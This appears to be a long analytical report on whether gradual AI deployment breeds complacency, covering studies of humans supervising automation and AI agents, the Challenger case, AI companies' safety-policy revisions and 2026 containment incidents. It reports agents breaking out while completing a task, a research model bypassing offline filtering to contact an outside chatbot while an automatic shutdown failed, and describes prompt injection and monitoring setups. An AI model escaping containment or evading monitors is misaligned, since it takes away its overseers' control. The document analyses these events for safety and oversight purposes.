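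People whose only task was to watch the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other things to do. People who use AI agents usually have other things to do, since they hand work to agents to free up time.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people always pay less attention to a better machine. It could even support the case for gradual deployment, if frequent new versions with different weaknesses keep users alert. But reliability in the simulator changed every ten minutes, while new models come out every few months, so the result may not apply to them.

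People can also keep checking but stop taking in what they see. Manzey and colleagues asked engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was right several times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment, 18 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Among students who worked without the aid, 93% diagnosed the same fault correctly.

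In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the diagnosis. Four of the five couldn't report the readings correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

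### Months with driver assistance

People use driver assistance for months, much longer than the hours a laboratory session lasts. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks. The cars could steer and control their own speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. None had used such a system before. The researchers recorded the drivers on camera and, on one random day each week, told them to drive without the automation.

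Among drivers whom the car warned for not watching the road or not holding the wheel, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Drivers also used their phones more, including on the days without automation, so they seem to have grown more relaxed about the car in general, not just about its automation.

Drivers texted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on control days, when they had to drive by hand. They tended to switch the automation off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when a sensible driver would also put the phone down. Without the control days, it would have been easy to attribute the extra texting to the automation. However, the study had only 30 drivers and could have missed a modest effect.

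The extra warnings could mean that drivers' attention lapsed more often, or that they had learned how little the car required of them. A study of 14 new Tesla drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the second explanation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the rate of first reminders to hold the wheel rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of more serious warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to stop the warnings from escalating, and they looked away from the road more around each reminder. They could satisfy the car's check without watching the road, just as a user can click "approve" without reading what an AI agent is asking to do.

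Not every study finds a change over time. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) followed ten drivers through a month of manual driving and two months with automation. The drivers' head movements didn't change as they gained experience, but head position was a poor guide to where they were paying attention.

### Do reviewers wave through AI-written code?

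Reviewing code from AI agents is much closer to the job that worries critics of gradual deployment. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, an agent can propose a change to a project, and a human reviewer then approves it, asks for revisions or just comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 such reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

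| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

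Approval of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to about 39% in June, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. A general increase in reviewers' leniency therefore doesn't explain the rise.

Better AI code could explain part of this, perhaps a large part. A reviewer who reads every line as carefully as before will approve more and comment less if the code contains fewer faults. If reviewers write one comment for each fault they find, for example, 22% fewer faults would lead to 22% fewer comments with no change in care. The comparison with human-written code can't rule this out, because developers updated all four of the main agents during 2025, which could have improved AI code without affecting human-written code.

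Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakening response to something people meet repeatedly without consequence, fits the data better than justified trust. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply, while the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This argument is weak because the number of comments depends on how many faults there are to find as well as how hard the reviewer looks. A review containing only comments also doesn't count as an approval, so approval rates would tend to rise as comments fall, even without habituation.

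The paper's better argument is that approval was more closely related to each reviewer's own experience than to the date. If better agents fully explained the rise in approval, new and experienced reviewers working in the same month should have become more approving together. But the effects of experience and time are hard to separate, because half of the reviewers contributed 17 reviews or fewer and every reviewer gained experience as time passed. Teams may also learn which tasks to give an agent, in which case experienced reviewers would receive better code even if the agent hadn't changed.

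The median time between an agent's proposal and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Proposals probably waited longer in a queue, though nobody measured how long people spent reading them. Overworked reviewers might skim even if they trust the agent no more than before. Even in their latest reviews, people approved fewer than half of the changes, so most of them were not approving everything automatically.

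Yu and colleagues show that approval rose and comments fell, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so their study does not establish that reviewers missed more errors. A count of the faults later found in approved code would help settle whether they did.

### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

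Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions of experience stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction to the agent's next stop), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people check more selectively as they gain experience. In its account, beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

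Interruptions may have risen only because people had stopped approving steps in advance. A beginner can prevent a mistake by refusing permission, but someone who has switched on automatic approval can stop the agent only by interrupting it. People could therefore interrupt more while supervising less overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone.

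Interrupting an agent also works only if the user notices the problem in time. That is usually good enough for programmers, who can undo most mistakes. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, such as emails to customers.

The comparison between beginners and veterans has other weaknesses, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push beginners towards approving each step, so some of the later change may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. All the users in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the agent about five times a day for months, and people who distrusted it had probably stopped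 using it long before reaching that number.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own staff were justified in intervening less, because the agent may have needed less help. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task and still do something harmful along the way.

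### One dangerous command among many safe ones

A later experiment, unlike the usage data, included a known error for people to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

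Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Better code might explain the fall among the GitHub reviewers, but it can't explain this one, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared. However, testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 requests more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

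The testers worked in a practice environment with no code or customers of their own to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. People might read more carefully when their company's database is at stake. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a poor human score, because it published the study to justify a product change that would have software, instead of the user, approve or block most of the agent's actions.

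Real users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate would be about right if 97% of the requests were harmless, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which is more revealing. They reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as disliking the design, but they are evidently reading them. People seem able to pay attention to an occasional decision that matters to their work, but not to dozens of small ones that almost never matter.

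People get little chance to learn from experience that they are missing dangerous requests. Suppose a programmer receives 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Approving a request is then the right decision 9,999 times in 10,000, and a dangerous one arrives on average once every 100 working days. If the programmer catches 5% of the dangerous requests, as the testers did late in their sessions, the average time between catches is about eight years.

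### Quick lapses and lasting habits

People in these experiments quickly became complacent. Those in the flight simulator became less attentive after about 20 minutes, and Anthropic's testers did so within a single session. In the second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that students were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

This weakens one argument against gradual deployment. If an hour of reliable work is enough to make people complacent, keeping earlier models private would only delay the problem, because people would soon become complacent about the first very capable agent they used.

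Years of gradual deployment could still do harm if people carry habits from one model to the next. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Such a rule stays in the settings file when a new model arrives, unless the user or the company removes it, even though the user wrote it after using an older model. The permission may well be justified for the newer model, but nobody has made that decision. Lee and See would describe this as low resolution, because the user's trust has not changed with the system's abilities.

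### What could keep people checking?

The flight-simulator experiment suggests giving the person who monitors the system no other work. This might be justified for an agent that can switch off part of a power grid, but it makes little sense for a programmer who uses an agent to save time.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too much of the same agent's work, but they haven't tested the idea. Rotation every few months would be too slow to prevent lapses that begin within an hour. Shorter shifts seem more promising, though a replacement who doesn't know the project may miss faults the regular reviewer would catch. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection whenever a reviewer approves many changes in a row. A long run of approvals can be correct, so the second inspection should count missed faults rather than treat the run itself as evidence of carelessness.

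Planted errors would provide such a count. If organisations also told reviewers which ones they had missed, reviewers would have a reason to keep looking and would get feedback that could otherwise take years. Planting errors can be safe, since the dangerous command shown to Anthropic's testers could never run. But a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors might still be missing one in ten, by the 3/n rule that doctors use for operations without complications. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, as Tesla drivers learned the timing of the reminders, so whoever writes them would need to keep inventing new ones.

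Seeing an aid fail seems to help people stay alert. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it was wrong again at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Among those who worked with the aid longest, trust slowly recovered after the early failure, but they kept checking 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the group that had seen no failure. People may therefore keep a habit of checking even after their trust has mostly recovered.

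Telling people to be careful probably achieves less than letting them experience a failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from following faulty automated advice, and that both experts and novices are susceptible. The life-support students had a more vivid lesson than a warning, because the aid actually misled them. The effect lasted through the experiment, but that took only a few hours, and the later failure was of the same general kind as the first. Early AI agents failed often enough to provide many such lessons without anyone arranging them. As agents improve, users will see fewer failures in ordinary work, and organisations that want staff to remember that agents can fail will have to stage failures.

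Another option is to ask people for fewer approvals. Users who reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests might supervise better if the agent showed them only one plan and a few important actions. Anthropic accordingly advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells agents, but the tester study supports it.

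Software could then check the routine actions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the commands that the company tested on the 1,053 people. It blocked 800 that people had approved and would have allowed only 6 that people refused. Using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Evidence from real use is weaker but also favors the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose which to use, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

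A human reviewer could contribute more if the software sent them only the doubtful cases. In a hypothetical company, agents issue 100,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The software approves 99,900 and sends the reviewer 100, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Nearly one in ten of the commands the reviewer sees is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 if they reviewed every command, so careful reading catches a dangerous command often enough to sustain the habit.

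The tenth dangerous command is among the 99,900 that the software passed. If the reviewer inspects a random 1% of those, the chance of finding it is only 1%. Month after month, the inspections will usually find nothing, giving the reviewer the same reason to stop inspecting that programmers had to stop reading permission requests. People would then be complacent about the software that checks the agent's actions, as they had been about the actions themselves.

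Users who rely on the automatic check may also be out of practice when they have to approve actions themselves again. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so users have to take over just when the agent keeps trying actions that the check classifies as unsafe.

Planted errors could test the checking software as well as the people, but few users could run such tests on software that a company operates and updates. Most of that work falls to the company's own staff, who can also grow complacent. A whole organisation can come to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance.

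## Do AI companies tighten or loosen their safeguards as experience grows?

OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. They relaxed several written commitments between 2023 and early 2026, mainly citing competition or better ways of testing. OpenAI then imposed much stricter controls in the second half of 2026, after serious incidents involving its agents. Neither company cited a lack of incidents as its reason for relaxing a safeguard, but a lack of incidents can influence an organisation without its noticing, as Vaughan found at NASA.

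### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studies the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had designed the joint so that the gas would never damage the rings.

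NASA first found a damaged ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. According to Vaughan, engineers officially recognised a sign of danger, examined the evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and NASA launched again, a sequence it went on to repeat. The engineers had respectable reasons, since tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and there was a second ring behind the first. But when damage reappeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design, which allowed none.

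The damage got worse in 1985, when gas got past the first ring on one flight and damaged the second ring on another. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the problem, then waived it for each flight that followed. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the engineers couldn't prove that the cold would make the joint fail. Thiokol's managers then withdrew it.

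Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, and that each decision seemed reasonable because it differed so little from the one before. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Some at NASA had argued that an O-ring that burned only a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the O-rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any burning was a sign that something was wrong.

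He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all succeeding if the engineers were right, and were almost certain to succeed if the managers were. Those successes therefore did little to show who was right, and the damaged rings were much better evidence.

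### Are AI companies doing the same?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Language models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, a trick known as prompt injection. Yet companies increasingly let agents take important actions based on a model's output. Most of the time this goes well, so companies become less careful or stop checking altogether. Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

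The programmer Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm and made headlines. Rogue agents did make headlines in 2026, but in the best-known case, the hacking of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out while trying to complete a task, not because of prompt injection. Companies could respond by containing their agents better and still neglect prompt injection by outside attackers.

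What Rehberger describes resembles what happened at NASA, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it is the same. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email its AI agents send. A manager makes an exception for one urgent project, nobody complains, and a year later no project requires approval. This would be normalization of deviance if the only reason for the change was that nobody had complained. But the company would have had a good reason to change the rule if the manager had checked 5,000 emails and found that the agents made fewer mistakes than staff did.

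An investigator would therefore need the original rule, a record of the exceptions, and the reasons given at the time. Vaughan could reconstruct all three from NASA's records, but AI companies publish very little of theirs. Interviews could help, especially with newcomers. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes an otherwise excellent employer that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year, which the people who stayed considered normal.

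Many companies that sell agents may never have had a rule against trusting a model's output. If so, their standards were low to begin with, and they haven't drifted from them. This could be just as dangerous as drift, but enforcing the existing rules wouldn't fix it.

OpenAI's past monitoring is a borderline case. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run or other use in which its models had access to tools. But it had deliberately concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The gap was a departure from OpenAI's standards only if those standards required complete coverage.

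### What the companies rewrote

Published safety policies are a better place to look for drift because anyone can compare one version with the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards. Companies generally say they will update their policies, so a revision is not in itself a breach. It would be more worrying if a company relaxed a limit just before it took effect, without new evidence that the danger was smaller.

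OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a new version in April 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and made major revisions in October 2024 and February 2026.

| Change | Direction | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser | Other company rules deal with it |
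| OpenAI, 2025: dropped the promise to test at every doubling of training compute | Vaguer | Automated tests suit more frequent model updates |
| OpenAI, 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system | Looser | The rival may already have changed the overall risk |
| OpenAI, 2025: added reports on safeguards to those on capabilities | Stricter | Leaders need evidence that safeguards work |
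| Anthropic, 2024: lengthened one testing interval from three months to six | Looser | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
| Anthropic, 2026: withdrew its unconditional promise to pause | Looser | Pausing alone could leave less careful rivals ahead |
| Anthropic, 2026: added regular public risk reports | Stricter | Outsiders can better judge its decisions |

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. This was one of the framework's more popular parts. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's interval, provided OpenAI stuck to its plan, because some abilities had emerged fully within a fivefold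 increase, so a dangerous change might happen within a threefold one and Anthropic could miss it. Sixteen months later, OpenAI dropped the fixed interval.

OpenAI reasonably argued that developers can improve a model considerably without much more training compute, and that automated tests can run on every update. But the change removed a rule that outsiders could easily check.

The Decoder pointed out that the new framework also appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Shorter reviews could easily conceal normalization of deviance, because a quick review feels adequate after a series of safe launches. But a good automated test may find as much in a day as people used to find in a month. OpenAI could compare the old and new processes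 by planting dangerous behaviours in a model and counting how many each process catches.

The clause about rivals in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* attracted more attention. Under it, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

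This reasoning makes sense when anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, because OpenAI then prevents less harm by refusing the same request. It makes less sense when a second dangerous model would add to the harm, for instance by reaching far more people. The last condition prevents companies from undercutting one another indefinitely, but if every company adopted the clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

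Anthropic originally promised to pause training whenever its safeguards weren't good enough for a model's capabilities, whatever other companies did. In February 2026, it revised its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe. It also said that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the security that the most capable models would need.

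The timing looks bad, because a promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when no model was near the limit, but is hard to keep once one is. The timing of an earlier amendment looks bad too. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that its next level of security had to withstand, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that level.

Even so, neither change closely matches what Vaughan found. NASA's engineers thought they were still meeting their standard, whereas Anthropic publicly replaced its promise and gave reasons. In 2026 it said it was responding to competition. Changing a promise openly may be no safer, but it lets critics dispute the company's reasons.

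### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's framework led the company to restrict one of its most valuable models, Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework obliged the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

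OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold. NASA's managers did the reverse the night before the Challenger launch, when they wanted proof that the launch was unsafe. It also helped that OpenAI had published its first framework in 2023, well before any model came close to that threshold.

The restrictions didn't delay Astra for long. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 the company had launched the model, and customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Five weeks may have been long enough to build good safeguards, but the quick launch shows that a Critical rating does not by itself keep a model off the market.

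On August 18, OpenAI announced broader changes in response to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also extended its monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

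When the system raised its most serious alert, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

About a month later, the new arrangements partly failed. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an external chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

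OpenAI did not treat its departure from its own standard as normal. It suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run instead.

OpenAI then began changing how it decides whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

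A safety case could help prevent the kind of drift that Vaughan described. It requires a company to state why a system is safe, so a reviewer could see and reject the argument that "the last one was fine." But NASA also had formal reviews, and its engineers wrote careful justifications for continuing to fly the shuttle despite O-ring damage. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer is willing and able to reject it.

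In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Training now takes place offline. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system is supposed to stop the training job automatically, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

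The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September, a person knew about the alert for more than two hours before anyone stopped the model, so a faster switch would have made little difference. The automatic stop would have helped, but it failed. OpenAI's first framework included "safety drills" to test how the company would respond to emergencies. A drill that simulated an escape and timed the response could have exposed the broken shutdown before a real incident.

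### Do warnings travel inside a company?

Engineers at Thiokol warned against launching Challenger, but NASA's most senior officials never heard the warning. Good monitoring is of limited use to an AI company if the people who see a problem are afraid to report it or can't get anyone to listen.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had lost trust in the researchers after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't publicly identify the information.

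Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

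The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish an inconvenient employee. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so at least some of the bad news had reached outsiders before the dismissals.

The effect on the remaining staff may matter more. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not exactly what they did, may decide it is safest to tell an outside evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this risk by describing the forbidden conduct precisely, without revealing the sensitive information.

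Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a change, because a company with no problems and a company with frightened employees may both report very little. A regular anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had seen a safety problem and whether they had reported it. If the share who had seen problems stayed the same while the share who reported them fell, that would show that fewer warnings were being passed on.

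*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. But OpenAI had already ended its September pause. Its own employees had decided that the fixes were good enough, while the company was losing time and money to the pause.

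### Experience, competition, law or incidents?

Incidents and internal tests best explain the tightening of 2026. OpenAI cited both in August, and the escape on September 20 led directly to the second pause. OpenAI's framework would have required restrictions on Astra even without the Hugging Face hack. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since Siddiqui mentions employee resignations and viral warnings from former researchers.

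Public release contributed little to these lessons. The Hugging Face incident and the September escape both happened during internal work, and OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities before releasing it.

Competition probably explains more of the loosening than a safe record does. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause both refer to what other developers might do. Companies have also dropped restrictions that had little to do with a model's capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A series of uneventful releases may have made all these decisions easier, but direct evidence of that is hard to find.

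The pauses show that companies sometimes hold back despite competition. OpenAI called its decision to stop training and evaluation costly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It proposed that developers agree on successive limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. But such coordination carries legal risks. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

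Law has had a smaller but clearer effect. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its voluntary framework, saying that other rules would cover it. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document has a category for "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. This restores persuasion only partly, because OpenAI describes its approach to the risk as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

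It is too early to know whether the stricter controls of 2026 will last. After losing Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. Seventeen years after that accident, it lost Columbia because insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power, will be easiest to cut after it has found nothing for a long time.

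## Do governments and other institutions keep up with what deployment shows?

Governments often react to an important AI release within a year, but they take much longer to make binding rules. They can move within weeks in an emergency, as the United States did in 2026, though officials then have to invent the procedure as they go. The delay matters because AI companies can drop most of their voluntary safeguards at any time. If OpenAI decided to cut its monitoring, preventing it might require someone outside the company with the knowledge and authority to object.

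### Too early to know, too late to change

Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) uses the term "pacing problem" for when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The British academic David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

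The two ideas describe problems that can occur separately, though Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats them as descriptions of the same timing issue. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it might still not know what the law should say. A slow legislature can be late even when everybody agrees on what the law should require.

Gradual deployment helps with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials can watch people use a weak system before a strong one arrives. According to Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma*, he recommended a similar approach called "Intelligent Trial and Error", which meant keeping technologies flexible and correctable and changing them in small steps, with feedback. AI companies often do move in small steps, but they can correct a model only while they keep it on their own servers, since they can't recall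 weights that people have downloaded.

The second half of the dilemma probably gets worse. If the fifth model in a series reveals a danger, customers have already built their work around the first four. Antoine Vergne, who helps run a group that involves citizens in public decisions, argues in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* that democratic oversight becomes "exponentially harder" to add once AI is part of a society's infrastructure. No one knows exactly how fast the difficulty grows, and the rate depends on what a new rule demands. A law that required safer models might hardly disturb customers, who already accept a different model every few months. But hospitals would be badly disrupted if a law stopped them from using AI to sort emergency patients, and the disruption would grow with every year they had relied on it.

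Regulators also have more developers to deal with over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3, and conclude that controlling the models themselves will become less feasible.

Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, lists AI's rapid iterative development among the features that make the Collingridge dilemma worse. If a company releases a model every four months, and legislators take 32 months to turn evidence about one model into a legal duty, eight more models will have come out by the time the duty exists. A duty that concerns a particular weakness of the first model may then be useless, but a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days would work as well for the ninth model as for the first. Legislators can therefore partly avoid the problem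 by regulating companies' conduct rather than models' capabilities.

A government could instead follow the precautionary principle, which the American Academy of Actuaries describes as delaying a technology until people fully understand its risks, with the burden of proof on its makers. Delay would prevent dependence on the technology from building up and give legislators more time. But legislators would also lose much of the experience that supporters of gradual deployment expect them to learn from, so officials would need good evidence from private tests.

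### How long did the rules take?

ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, is a convenient starting point for comparing governments because it showed almost everyone what language models could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, had a similar effect on American officials in April 2026.

| Place | What people saw | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
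| European Union | ChatGPT | Duties for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| United States | ChatGPT | Presidential order on AI safety, October 2023 | 11 months |
| California | ChatGPT | Law on frontier models takes effect, January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| United Kingdom | ChatGPT | Government opens a testing institute, November 2023 | 1 year |
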